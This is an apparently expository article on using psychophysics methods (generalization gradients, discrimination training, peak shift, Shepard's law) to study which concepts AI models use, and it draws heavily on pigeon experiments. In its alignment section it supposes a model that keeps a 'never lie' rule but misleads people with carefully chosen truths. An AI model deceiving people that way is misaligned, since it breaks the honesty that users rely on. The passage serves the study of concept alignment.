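# Using the methods of psychophysics to find out which concepts an AI model uses

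## What does it mean to find out which concepts a model uses?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how differences between things in the world relate to the differences a subject perceives. Many of its methods don't require talking to the subject, so they suit the study of animals. For example, researchers can study what a pigeon takes a picture to show by recording which pictures it pecks. Researchers have since used the same kinds of test on artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, to find out which concepts a network uses and whether they match the human concepts with the same names.

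In the best-known of the animal experiments, from 1964, the Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland projected colour slides onto a small screen in front of hungry pigeons. Half of the 80 slides showed a human figure, according to *Picture-object recognition in pigeons* by Delius, Emmerton and colleagues. The pigeons got grain for pecking several times at a slide with a person in it, and nothing for pecking at any other slide. After about 700 trials they pecked more at the slides with people. Herrnstein and Loveland then showed them 80 new slides, and the birds immediately pecked more at the ones with people. The pictures of people had little in common visually. Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, mention single people, groups and parts of people, close up and far off, in different postures and clothes.

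Twelve years later, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, got similar results with trees, water and one particular woman, photographed from time to time over a year. They scored each bird by the chance that it would peck faster at a slide from the rewarded class than at one from the other class, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. On slides new to the birds, the typical score was about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman. The slides were not easy to sort, since the non-trees included a picture of celery, and snow and ice without liquid water counted as non-water.

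### What had the birds learned?

Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation demands one (quoted in Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*). They suspected that the pigeons already had the concept of a person before the experiment and applied it to the slides. Dittrich and Adam (2010) call that far from self-evident. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 310 million years ago, and the two visual systems have developed separately ever since, so a photograph made for human eyes may look quite different to a bird. Delius and colleagues add that, on a strict reading of the later experiment with the woman, some pigeons learned that certain pictures were worth pecking and others were not. It is largely unknown which characteristics of the pictures they used.

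In a follow-up in the 1980s, Greene found that pigeons which could tell pictures with humans from pictures without them relied mostly on something in the background. A background can predict grain if people appear more often in some places than in others. Edwards and Honig then trained pigeons on pairs of pictures that had the same background, with a person in only one of them. Because the background no longer predicted grain, the birds learned to go by the person.

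The *controlling feature* is the property of the input that determines the response, and it may not be the one the trainer intended. Pusch and colleagues describe a model of pigeon learning that explains why. The model treats each picture as a set of visual elements, some common to most members of a category and some found in only one picture. Learning strengthens the link between an element and a response to the extent that the element predicts reward, whether or not it is the element the trainer has in mind.

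A subject can ignore a feature that it is able to detect. Lea and Wills recall an experiment with artificial "seeds" that varied in five geometrical ways, all equally good guides to reward. One of the five never came to control the pigeons' pecking, though it did so easily when it was the only guide. The difference between detecting a feature and acting on it will come up again when researchers look inside networks.

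### The parts of a concept

Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues note in *Concept Learning in Animals* (2008) that the word "concept" has no generally accepted definition. Some psychologists use it to mean a mental representation, others a well-defined class. For subjects that cannot report on their minds, the most workable definition goes back to Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld, who wrote in 1950 that the essence of concepts is "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes". Here, *concept* similarly means whatever leads a subject to treat some cases alike and others differently, whether or not the subject has a word for it.

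A pigeon that pecks correctly at a dozen pictures of cars and a dozen of chairs may simply have memorized 24 pictures. *Conceptualization in pigeons* (2016) therefore adds to the definition that the bird must also respond correctly to new members of each class, including ones it can tell apart from the old. In an experiment in the same article, three groups of pigeons learned to report cats, flowers, cars and chairs by pecking one of four keys. Birds that saw a single picture per category reached 70% accuracy fastest, in six days on average, but scored 27% on new pictures, where guessing gives 25%. Birds that trained on 12 pictures per category took 22 days to reach 70% and then scored 62% on new pictures. The training results alone would have suggested that the first group had learned the categories better.

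A concept in this sense has three parts that an experimenter can measure separately: which cases it covers, where its boundary lies and how sharp it is, and how similar the cases inside it are to each other. Zentall and colleagues give an example of the third from an experiment in which rhesus monkeys moved a lever one way if two successive pictures were identical and another way if they differed. The monkeys' mistakes showed which pictures they found alike. They tended to confuse one fruit with another, as a person might, and they also grouped monkey faces with human faces and trees with flowers.

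Correct answers on ordinary cases don't show which concepts a model uses. Suppose a trainer wants a system to recognize lies, and draws all the examples from the art trade. In every example labelled "lie", a swindler knowingly sells a forgery as genuine. In every other example, an honest dealer correctly describes a genuine painting. One system might learn the concept "false statement" and another the concept "attempt to deceive", and both would get every training example right.

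| Case | In training? | "False statement" | "Attempt to deceive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler calls a known forgery genuine | Yes | Lie | Lie |
| An honest dealer calls a genuine painting genuine | Yes | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| An honest dealer, fooled by a forgery, calls it genuine | No | Lie | Not a lie |
| A swindler calls a painting genuine, wrongly believing it a forgery | No | Not a lie | Lie |

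The trainer could not tell the systems apart even with a million more examples of the first two kinds. To do that, the trainer has to look for honest mistakes and accidental truths.

The training examples also leave the other two parts of the concept undetermined. They contain no exaggerations or half-truths, so they don't show where between sales talk and fraud either system starts labelling statements as lies, or how abruptly. And two systems could agree on every verdict while one grouped lies by subject and the other by the harm they do. If both then learned that a harmless lie about a painting was forgivable, the first might extend the lesson to other lies about art and the second to other harmless lies.

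Any of these differences between a model's concept and the human concept with the same name is a *concept mismatch*. A mismatch is easy to overlook when the model performs well. In their follow-up with Cable, Herrnstein and Loveland conclude that the pigeons' principles of classification approximate human ones "at least in complexity", but two equally complex principles can still pick out different things. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013), who studied pigeons that sorted birds from mammals, conclude that the animals probably reduce such problems to a few visual features. A category based on a few features can agree with the human one as long as the pictures are typical.

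### A subject that can talk

Unlike a pigeon, a language model (a network trained to continue text) can answer questions, but its answers may not show which concepts it uses. If asked what a lie is, it will give a decent definition. That definition is one more response, and the process that produces it may not be the one that produces the model's verdicts when it has to sort actual statements. The text the model learns from is full of definitions, so it can learn to produce them whether or not it sorts cases accordingly.

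*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even when the definition was right, every model often failed to classify, generate or edit examples of the concept. These models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, so the failure rates are out of date, but the reason for testing use separately from definition still holds.

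*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) takes an older, philosophical version of the same worry from W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean a temporal stage of a rabbit or an undetached part of one, and all of these fit whatever the linguist sees the speaker do. If Quine's argument works, it also applies to behavioural tests, since no amount of observed behaviour would rule out every rival meaning. The practical problem is easier, because a tester who wants to know whether a model uses "wolf" to mean wolves or snow can show it a wolf on grass.

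That example comes from a real image classifier, cited by Rane and colleagues, that had learned to apply the label "wolf" when there was snow behind the animal. Its makers chose the training photographs to produce this result, so the case shows that the problem can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The same problem can arise unintentionally with medical images. *AI doesn't 'see' the way that you do*, by Robbins, Daggett and Hout, describes the risk that a system will learn to associate disease with the source of an image, or with some recurring flaw in it, instead of the visible signs of illness.

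### From weights and tones to words

Psychophysics began in the nineteenth century with simple quantities such as the heaviness of weights and the brightness of lights. An experimenter changes the stimulus by a known amount and records how large the change seems to the subject. Photographs and sentences have no single quantity to change, but an experimenter can still test whether a person or a model treats a fib as more similar to a fraud than to an honest mistake.

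Three methods from psychophysics matter here. A *generalization gradient* is a curve that shows how a trained response weakens as test cases become less like the training case. *Discrimination training* teaches a subject to respond to one kind of case and to respond differently, or not at all, to another. The subject's responses to new cases then show what it learned to rely on. *Multidimensional scaling* uses judgments of similarity, or confusions like those of the monkeys, to make a map that places cases close together when the subject treats them as alike.

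A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A basic layer computes many different weighted sums of the incoming numbers, adds an offset to each, and puts each result through a simple non-linear function. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b are the weights and offsets set by training, f is the non-linear function, and h is the outgoing list. The layers of a language model are more elaborate, but they also turn lists of numbers into lists of numbers. The list that a layer produces is the network's *hidden state* at that layer, which changes from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

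A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often thousands. Two inputs give two points, and the ordinary distance between them is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Many studies instead use the angle between the two lists, which ignores their overall magnitude. Psychophysicists want to measure how different two things are to the subject, and using either figure for this requires the same caution as the artificial seeds, because a network's hidden states may differ in ways that never affect its output. Rane and colleagues add that similarity between a model's internal geometry and a human one gives clues, but doesn't guarantee that the model uses human concepts in a human way. The same caution applies to probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a named property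 from hidden states.

An experimenter can change what a network does in two ways. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, and it most resembles what Herrnstein and Loveland did with grain. *Prompting* means putting instructions or examples into the input. It leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect lasts only while that text is there. Networks are in some ways much better subjects than pigeons. Their weights change only when someone trains them, so an experimenter can ask a thousand test questions without altering the network, and can start again from an identical copy.

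### Do the concepts have to match?

Knowing which concepts a model uses matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Discussion of alignment has mostly been about values, but Rane and colleagues argue that concepts have to come first, because people state and apply their values in terms of concepts. They give the example of an adult and a young child sharing out juice. The child believes that a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The two may agree that the shares should be fair and still disagree about which shares are fair. Rane and colleagues also cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They say the system had no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

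The point of the invented lie detectors also applies to a model's own behavior. If a model held firmly to the rule "never lie", but its concept of a lie was "false statement", the rule would not stop it from misleading people with carefully chosen truths, even though nothing would be wrong with its values as stated.

An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), formalizes the argument using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. Suppose a woman walks the long way home because her mental map lacks a footbridge. An observer who assumes she knows about the bridge will conclude that she dislikes it, and watching her for another month will only make the observer more confident. The paper shows that ignoring a person's concepts can produce systematic errors of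 this sort about the person's values. It proposes inferring concepts and values together, and in its experiments human participants did reason about the concepts behind another agent's actions.

"Prerequisite" would be too strong a word if it meant complete agreement, because people don't fully agree on concepts either. Rane and colleagues give the example of two people who hear "apple" and think of different fruit, one sweet and red, the other tart and green, but can still buy apples together. In their other examples, "love" and "democracy", people differ far more but can still talk their way to a clearer understanding. Rane and colleagues therefore say only that a model should share concepts with people at least as much as people share them with each other. Robbins and colleagues likewise see no need for AI to process information exactly as people do.

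A mismatch between a model's concept and a human's can be harmless, as when they differ over which apple is the most typical, or deadly, as when they differ over who counts as a pedestrian. A model with either mismatch can still score almost perfectly on ordinary cases, so a tester has to try unusual ones to find the mismatch before it does harm. The simplest way is to start from a case on which the model and the human agree and change it in measured steps.

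## What does a generalization gradient measure?

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured generalization gradients in pigeons using coloured light. Colour is useful here because an experimenter can set a light's wavelength exactly, in nanometres (nm), and then test lights that differ from the training light by, for example, 10 or 50 nm.

In the best-known part of the experiment, pigeons learned to peck at a patch of light with a wavelength of 550 nm, which people see as yellowish green. Only some pecks earned grain, at unpredictable moments. The university course text *Attention & Categorization* explains that an animal used to occasional rewards keeps responding for a long time after they stop, which helps when testing without rewards. After this training, Guttman and Kalish stopped the grain, lit the patch with one wavelength after another in random order, and counted the pecks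 at each.

The birds pecked most at around 550 nm, and less and less on either side of it. According to a summary in *Experiments in Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1958), the rate of pecking falls in proportion to how far the new wavelength is from the trained one. Taken literally, that would give the gradient straight sides, like a tent.

*Attention & Categorization* warns that an animal may learn during testing that the new lights never bring food, which would make the gradient steeper than it was at the start. One remedy is to show each group of animals just one new light and compare the groups.

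### Why the slopes were a puzzle

A pigeon sees some 10 nm differences in wavelength as larger than others. *The Colour Vision of the Pigeon* reports the smallest difference that the birds could detect at wavelengths from 400 to 680 nm. They were best at telling colours apart near 460, 530 and 595 nm. If a bird pecks at the wrong colour only because it mistakes that colour for the right one, its gradient should be steepest where it tells colours apart best.

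Guttman and Kalish trained other pigeons at other wavelengths and found no relation between the shape of a gradient and the just-noticeable difference (the smallest change a subject can detect) in that part of the spectrum, as Donald Blough (1961) recalls in *The shape of some wavelength generalization gradients*.

Later experiments weakened this result without reversing it. With training wavelengths from 480 to 645 nm and test steps as small as 2 nm, pigeons' gradients were consistently steeper in some parts of the spectrum than in others, and the differences were somewhat related to how well pigeons discriminate wavelengths. The gradients also became steeper when the lights were brighter. Honig and Urcuioli (1981) reviewed 25 years of such work in *The legacy of Guttman and Kalish (1956)*. They included discriminability, attention and inhibition (learning not to respond to something) among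 the influences on gradients. The slope of a gradient therefore depends both on how well the subject can tell the cases apart and on what it has learned to do about the difference.

### What a flat curve leaves open

Suppose a pigeon trained with 550 nm light pecks just as much at 600 nm. It may be unable to see the difference, or it may see the difference but treat it as irrelevant to whether it will get grain. The pecking is the same in both cases, so the experimenter can't tell which is true from the gradient alone.

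Psychologists argued about what a gradient measures long before 1956. Clark Hull held that whatever an animal learns about one stimulus automatically spreads to similar ones. Lashley and Wade replied that an animal trained with a single colour has had no reason to attend to colour, and starts to do so only when it has colours to compare. On their view, some of the slope in a gradient could come from the animal comparing colours during the test.

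A further test separates the two readings. The experimenter rewards pecks at 550 nm but not at 600 nm, and varies the brightness of both lights so that the bird can't use brightness to tell them apart. If the bird learns to peck only at 550 nm, it can see the difference in colour, and the curve was flat because it had been ignoring that difference. If it never learns, it probably can't see the difference, though too little training or too little hunger would produce the same result. The experimenter has to measure the gradient first, because this training teaches the bird to attend to colour.

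The two readings call for different ways of correcting an AI system. Suppose a lie detector labels both honest mistakes and frauds as lies. It needs better information about the speaker if it can't distinguish the two, but different training examples if it can.

Conversely, a subject may respond equally to two things without finding them similar. Blough, in *The Perception of Similarity*, imagines pigeons that get food with one random set of photographs and none with another. They may learn to respond equally to every photograph in the first set, but presumably not because those photographs look alike to them. Blough concludes that a gradient can contribute to a measure of similarity but doesn't define one.

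People's gradients are ambiguous too. In a typical experiment, a participant learns that a circle of a certain size comes with an electric shock, and the experimenter measures their response to larger and smaller circles. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* (2023) reports that people differ in the processes behind these responses. Someone who fears every dog after one bite may not have noticed what the dog looked like, or may remember it exactly and still consider all dogs dangerous.

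### Finding the subject's own scale

Wavelength is a physical scale, so a gradient plotted against it depends both on how far the subject extends what it has learned and on how the colours it sees are spaced along the spectrum. In 1965 the psychologist Roger Shepard found a way to separate the two.

In an invented example, pigeons trained at 550 nm peck half as much at 560 nm, while pigeons trained at 570 nm don't drop to half until 590 nm. If both groups generalize equally far from their training, the step from 550 to 560 nm is as large for a pigeon as the step from 570 to 590 nm. The experimenter can stretch the axis in the first region and compress it in the second until the two curves have the same shape. Distances along the redrawn axis measure how different the wavelengths are to the pigeon. According to Blough's figures for *The Perception of Similarity*, Shepard did this with five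 overlapping pigeon gradients, and two curves of rather different shapes became nearly identical.

Rescaling the axis for a single gradient would prove nothing, because stretching and compressing it can turn any steadily falling curve into any other. Overlapping gradients limit the choice of scale. The curves around 550 and 570 nm both cross the colours in between, so the same stretching must work for both. There might have been no scale on which all five curves matched, so the fact that they nearly did is evidence that the birds have a consistent scale.

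A single gradient also measures only distances from the training case. Blough asks what the 550 nm curve shows about how similar the other lights are to one another. If a bluer light and a redder one each get 40 pecks, they are equally far from 550 nm, but the curve doesn't show how far they are from each other. To measure that, the experimenter needs birds trained on one of the two.

### Shepard's law and where it comes from

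When Shepard plotted responses against the subject's own distances instead of physical ones, the curves from very different experiments looked alike. In 1987 he proposed that they all follow one law:

g(d) = exp(−kd)

Here d is the distance between the training case and the new case in the subject's *psychological space*, a map that places two things farther apart the more different they are to the subject. The response to the new case, as a fraction of the response to the training case, is g(d), and k is a positive number that sets how fast the response declines. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the data that Shepard fitted this way: geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colours for both humans and pigeons. In 2000 Ken Cheng trained honeybees to find sugar water at one spot and found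 that their responses to containers elsewhere fell exponentially with distance from it.

Shepard also gave a reason to expect such a curve. When a subject finds that something has an important consequence, such as a berry that is good to eat, it can assume that the thing belongs to a region of its psychological space where everything has the same consequence. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, call this the "consequential" region. The subject knows that the region includes the first berry, but not the region's location, size or shape. How readily the subject should eat a second berry then depends on how likely the region is to include that one too.

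The calculation is easiest when berries differ in only one way, such as colour, so that the region is an interval of length s. If every position of the interval that includes the first berry is equally likely, the chance that the interval also includes a second berry at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. For a known length, the gradient is therefore a straight line. When s is 4, for example, the chances at distances 1, 2 and 3 are 75, 50 and 25 per cent.

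But the subject doesn't know the length. Suppose it thinks lengths of 1 and 4 are equally likely. An interval of length 1 can't reach a berry at distance 1, so the chance there is the average of 0 and 75, or 37.5 per cent. At distance 2 it is 25 per cent, and at distance 3 it is 12.5 per cent. The chance falls by 62.5 percentage points over the first unit of distance, but by only 12.5 over each of the next two. Uncertainty about the length therefore turns the straight line into a curve that starts steep and levels off.

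With a full range of possible lengths, the average becomes an integral:

g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s) p(s) ds, taken over all lengths s greater than d

Here p(s) is the probability density of each length s, given that the region includes the first berry. The second derivative of g is p(d)/d, which is never negative, so the curve never gets steeper with distance, whatever lengths the subject expects. The curve is exactly exponential if, before finding any berry, the subject expected short regions to be more common than long ones, with density k·exp(−ks). A region's chance of including any given berry is proportional to its length, so finding the berry changes the density to p(s) = k²s·exp(−ks), and the integral then equals exp(−kd). Shepard tried various other assumptions about the regions, and most gave something close to an exponential.

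In this derivation, the subject can tell the stimuli apart. A bird can see that the second berry is redder than the first and still bet that it is edible. This is one reason the slope of a gradient needn't follow the just-noticeable difference.

The derivation applies to a subject that has met only one case. Shepard and Kannappan add that, as the subject learns which other cases have the consequence, the curve should move towards the actual probability of the consequence at each point. Someone who has safely eaten one brown mushroom can judge others only by their resemblance to it. If they eat fifty and fall ill after every dark one, their curve should stay level across the pale mushrooms and then drop sharply. A gradient therefore mostly reflects similarity after one example and the learned category after many.

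Navarro (2021), in *If Mathematical Psychology Did Not Exist We Might Need to Invent It*, offers the law and its later extensions as a counterexample to the complaint that psychology has no theories to build on. But a good fit doesn't confirm Shepard's explanation, because other explanations predict the same curve. Marjieh and colleagues mention derivations from maximum entropy and from efficient coding, the idea that a perceptual system makes the best use of limited capacity. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, derives the law from the requirement that its form stay the same when someone shifts or stretches the perceptual scale.

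### From responses to distances

Suppose k = 0.5, and set the response to the training case at 100. The law then predicts these responses:

| Distance from the training case | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exp(0) | 100 |
| 1 | exp(−0.5) | 61 |
| 2 | exp(−1) | 37 |
| 3 | exp(−1.5) | 22 |
| 4 | exp(−2) | 14 |

Each further unit of distance leaves 61 per cent of what was there before. The experimenter usually has the responses and wants the distances, so the formula has to run backwards:

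d = −ln(g)/k

With k = 0.5, a response of 37 per cent gives a distance of −ln(0.37)/0.5, or about 2, and a response of 50 per cent gives 1.39. The choice of k only sets the unit, like choosing between miles and kilometres, so if one case is twice as far away as another, it remains so for any k.

The calculation is much less reliable for distant cases. Measuring 63 per cent when the true value is 61 changes the calculated distance by less than 0.1, but measuring 7 per cent when the true value is 5 changes it by almost 0.7. Many subjects also respond a little to every case, however different it is from the training case. The experimenter has to subtract this floor first, or a case that has nothing in common with the training case will seem only moderately far away.

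### Does the law hold for photographs?

Most of the older evidence came from sets of no more than about 20 simple artificial stimuli. Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. These participants saw two pictures side by side and judged, for example, how likely the animal on the right was to have an invented enzyme, X132, if the animal on the left had it. Because participants knew nothing about the enzyme, they had to go by how the animals are related or how alike they seem.

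For each set of pictures and each kind of judgment, Marjieh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to make a four-dimensional map, then plotted the judgments against distance on it. The final step of the mapping uses only the order of the judgments, from most to least similar, so it guarantees that similarity falls with distance, but not that it falls exponentially. They compared an exponential with a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a flexible curve made of many joined pieces, which can take almost any shape. The table gives the percentage of the variation in the judgments that each explains.

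| Judgment | Pictures | Exponential | Straight line | Quadratic | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Animals | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Similarity | Fruits | 57.5 | 44.1 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| Similarity | Vegetables | 64.5 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Shared enzyme | Animals | 52.2 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Shared enzyme | Fruits | 32.0 | 30.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |
| Shared enzyme | Vegetables | 20.2 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.9 |

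The flexible curve is never as much as one percentage point better than the exponential, so the exponential missed hardly any pattern that a more complicated formula could capture. The low figures for vegetables reflect inconsistency in people's judgments more than a failure of the law. When Marjieh and colleagues split the enzyme judgments for vegetables into two random halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19, so no curve could have predicted them well.

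The results support the general shape, steep at first and then levelling off, better than they support the exact formula. A quadratic curve that bends the same way fits almost as well. In the enzyme task, which is closer to what Guttman and Kalish did, the exponential fits only about two points better than a straight line. The curves for that task level off well above zero, at about 0.15 for animals and 0.38 for vegetables on a scale from 0 to 1. People apparently thought any two vegetables might well share an enzyme.

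The two kinds of judgment correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Colour strongly organized the maps of fruits and vegetables, but people may have given it less weight when they thought about enzymes. So a gradient measures how far a subject extends one particular property, and the same subject may extend another property further, or in a different direction. A gradient can also measure how far a subject extends a word. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez reports an experiment in which people made up names for unfamiliar objects. The probability that two objects got the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

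### When a bell curve fits better

Marjieh and colleagues did not test the main alternative to the law, the Gaussian or bell curve, g(d) = exp(−cd²), in which the response falls exponentially with the square of the distance. According to *On the Dynamics of Generalization* (Staddon and Reid, 1990), commentators on Shepard's 1987 paper pointed out that experimenters find Gaussian gradients at least as often as exponential ones.

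The two curves differ most visibly at the top. An exponential comes to a point, so even a tiny change to the training case reduces the response, while a Gaussian has a rounded top, so small changes barely reduce it. If both curves fall to 61 per cent at distance 1, then at distance 0.1 the exponential has lost 5 per cent and the Gaussian only half of one per cent. Smoothly stretching the scale leaves the rounded top rounded, so it doesn't remove this difference.

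Using the wrong curve gives the wrong distances. At distance 2, this Gaussian has fallen to 14 per cent. An experimenter who assumed the exponential law with k = 0.5 would read that as a distance of 4, and would conclude that a case at distance 2 was four times as far away as a case at distance 1, rather than twice as far.

One reason to expect a Gaussian gradient is that the subject has trouble telling the cases apart. Cheng notes that Shepard's law isn't meant for this situation. A round top makes sense here, since a subject can't respond differently to a change it doesn't detect.

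Memory may also affect the gradient's shape. Staddon and Reid simulated a row of connected units, each representing a narrow range of a stimulus property such as wavelength. At every step, a unit's activation moves towards the average of its two neighbours'. While a stimulus keeps activating one unit, activation across the row forms a sharp, nearly exponential peak. Once the stimulus is gone, the peak becomes a Gaussian that keeps spreading. The model therefore predicts exponential gradients when the training case is still present and Gaussian ones after a delay. It's only a simulation, but it agrees with data that Shepard published in 1958. People saw a square and, after a pause, a second one, and their tendency to call the two the same followed a Gaussian that grew wider with longer pauses. In the experiment with photographs, both pictures were on the screen together, so Staddon and Reid's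 model would predict a roughly exponential gradient.

The shape of the gradient also depends on how the stimulus changes. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews experiments on animals from insects to humans. It finds that Gaussians describe the gradients better than exponentials do when a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation, as when a light changes colour but not brightness. When the change makes the stimulus stronger or weaker, the response often keeps rising in one direction past the training stimulus, so some new stimuli get a considerably stronger response than the familiar one.

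The exponential and the Gaussian both fall steadily with distance, so an experimenter can order the test cases by distance from the training case without knowing which curve applies. But this ordering depends on the training case getting the strongest response. Blough notes in *Theoretical Approaches to Similarity* that pigeons sometimes respond more to a new stimulus than to the one they were trained on, and do so repeatedly. In the best-known form, called peak shift, the strongest response moves away from a neighbouring case that went unrewarded in training.

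## What does discrimination training reveal?

Psychologists call the rewarded case in discrimination training S+ and the unrewarded one S−. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking at a green light (S+) but not for pecking at a yellow one (S−). If it comes to peck only at the green light, it has learned to tell the two lights apart, but not necessarily by colour. If the green light was also brighter, the bird may be pecking at bright lights.

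A *transfer test* can show which feature the bird uses. The experimenter takes features that occurred together in training and presents them separately, here with a dim green light and a bright yellow one. A bird that prefers the green light is using colour, and one that prefers the yellow light is using brightness. The experimenter gives no grain during the test, because the bird would start learning from it.

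### How S− decides what can matter

In H. M. Jenkins and R. H. Harrison's *Effect of discrimination training on auditory generalization* (1960), pigeons pecked a lit key for grain while a 1,000 Hz tone played. One group heard the tone all the time. When Jenkins and Harrison later played tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz, these birds pecked about equally during all of them. For another group, the tone alternated with silence, and pecks earned grain only during the tone, so silence was S−. These birds pecked most at around 1,000 Hz and much less at higher and lower tones. In a 1962 follow-up, S− was a 950 Hz tone, and the gradient was even steeper.

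For the birds that always heard the tone, it predicted grain no better than the lit key or the box did. When S− was silence, the key and the box no longer predicted grain, because they were there whether or not pecking produced it. When S− was a 950 Hz tone, the presence of a tone didn't predict grain either, so the birds could rely only on pitch.

A feature that S+ and S− share can't help a subject tell them apart. So an image classifier trained to distinguish dogs from empty landscapes doesn't need to use any feature that separates dogs from cats. It could do well by detecting fur.

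S− only limits which features can matter, though. If several remain, the subject's own tendencies determine which it uses. Lea and Wills describe chickens that saw patterns that differed in five features, each of which predicted reward equally well. Colour quickly came to control their pecking, and the other four features barely affected it. Rats in older experiments often chose by location even when location did not predict food.

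### Peak shift

The classic demonstration of peak shift dates from 1959. Hanson trained pigeons with the same 550 nm light that Guttman and Kalish had used, but added an S− of 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group. According to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, control birds trained without an S− pecked most at 550 nm, while the others pecked most at a shorter wavelength, on the side away from S−. The closer S− was to 550 nm, the larger the shift.

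Birds with an S− of 560 nm strongly preferred 540 nm to 550 nm, although only 550 nm had ever earned them grain. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) points out that the birds' pecking dropped sharply at 530 nm and below. Other researchers have since found peak shift in goldfish, chickens, rats, horses, monkeys and people, with stimuli that include tilted lines and faces.

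Kenneth Spence had published a theory in 1937 that predicts the effect. Reward creates a tendency to respond, which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar cases. Responding without reward creates an inhibition, which is strongest at S− and spreads in the same way. The strength of the response to any case is the tendency to respond minus the inhibition.

To see how this moves the peak, put S+ at 0 and S− at −1 on the subject's own scale, and suppose that both tendencies follow bell curves, with the inhibition half as strong:

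r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

| Position x | Tendency to respond | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (S−) | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 0 (S+) | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 0.3 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 0.835 | 0.139 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

A bell curve is nearly flat at the top, so moving from 0 to 0.3 reduces the tendency to respond by only 0.044. The same move reduces the inhibition by 0.088, because the inhibitory curve is already sloping there. r peaks where its slope is zero, which gives x = 0.5·(x + 1)·exp(−x − 0.5), or x ≈ 0.29. If S− moves to −2, the peak moves back to about 0.11, which agrees with Hanson's finding that the shift is smaller when S− is more distant.

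Sharply pointed exponential curves would give no shift. On the side of S+ away from S−, both curves shrink by the same proportion with every step, so their difference shrinks too. For example, at a distance x from S+, exp(−x) − 0.5·exp(−(x + 1)) equals 0.816·exp(−x). If Spence was right about the subtraction, Hanson's results are therefore evidence that these gradients have rounded tops.

The theory explains the height of the peak less well. Subtracting inhibition can only lower the response, but Hanson's birds pecked more at their shifted peaks than the control birds did at 550 nm.

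The shift may also depend on how the subject learned. Pigeons normally peck at S− many times before they stop. In *Wavelength generalization after discrimination learning with and without errors* (1964), Herbert Terrace reports training some birds to make almost no errors by introducing S− early, at first dimly and briefly. Both groups performed alike at the end of training, pecking at S+ and leaving S− alone, but Terrace found the peak shift only in birds that had made many errors.

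### Similarity or a rule?

Hanson's birds may have learned to peck either at lights that resembled 550 nm or at the greener of two lights. A transfer test with extreme cases can help distinguish these possibilities. If a subject responds by similarity, its response should fall again far beyond S+, as the pigeons' did at 530 nm. If it follows a rule such as "the greener one", it should find extreme cases easiest.

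People often show the second pattern. Livesey and McLaren trained 32 students to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green. Between the greens, the students also had to sort abstract patterns, which made the two greens hard to compare. After 48 trials with the greens, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. Livesey and McLaren then tested them without feedback on 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. At first the students did best on hues a few steps beyond the training colours, which is a peak shift in both directions. By the end of the test, they were more accurate the further a hue was from the training colours, all the way to the extremes. In a second experiment, the early peak shift appeared in people who couldn't say how the two greens differed. Livesey and McLaren think these people first went by similarity, then worked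 out the rule when the test showed them a wider range of colours.

Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, trained people to sort pictures of nine coloured circles into two categories. One category had bluer and larger circles, and the other had greener and smaller ones. Participants were told to attend to either colour or size. The test then varied one feature at a time. For one group, the rule a participant had learned still worked on every test picture. For the other, it was useful on only half of them, because on the rest the feature it relied on was midway between the categories. The first group's accuracy rose towards the extremes, but the second group showed a peak shift, even on the feature they had attended to. The second group's responses followed the rule or similarity depending on whether the rule had applied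 to the previous picture. The same training had evidently taught people to use both the rule and similarity, and the test conditions influenced which one they used.

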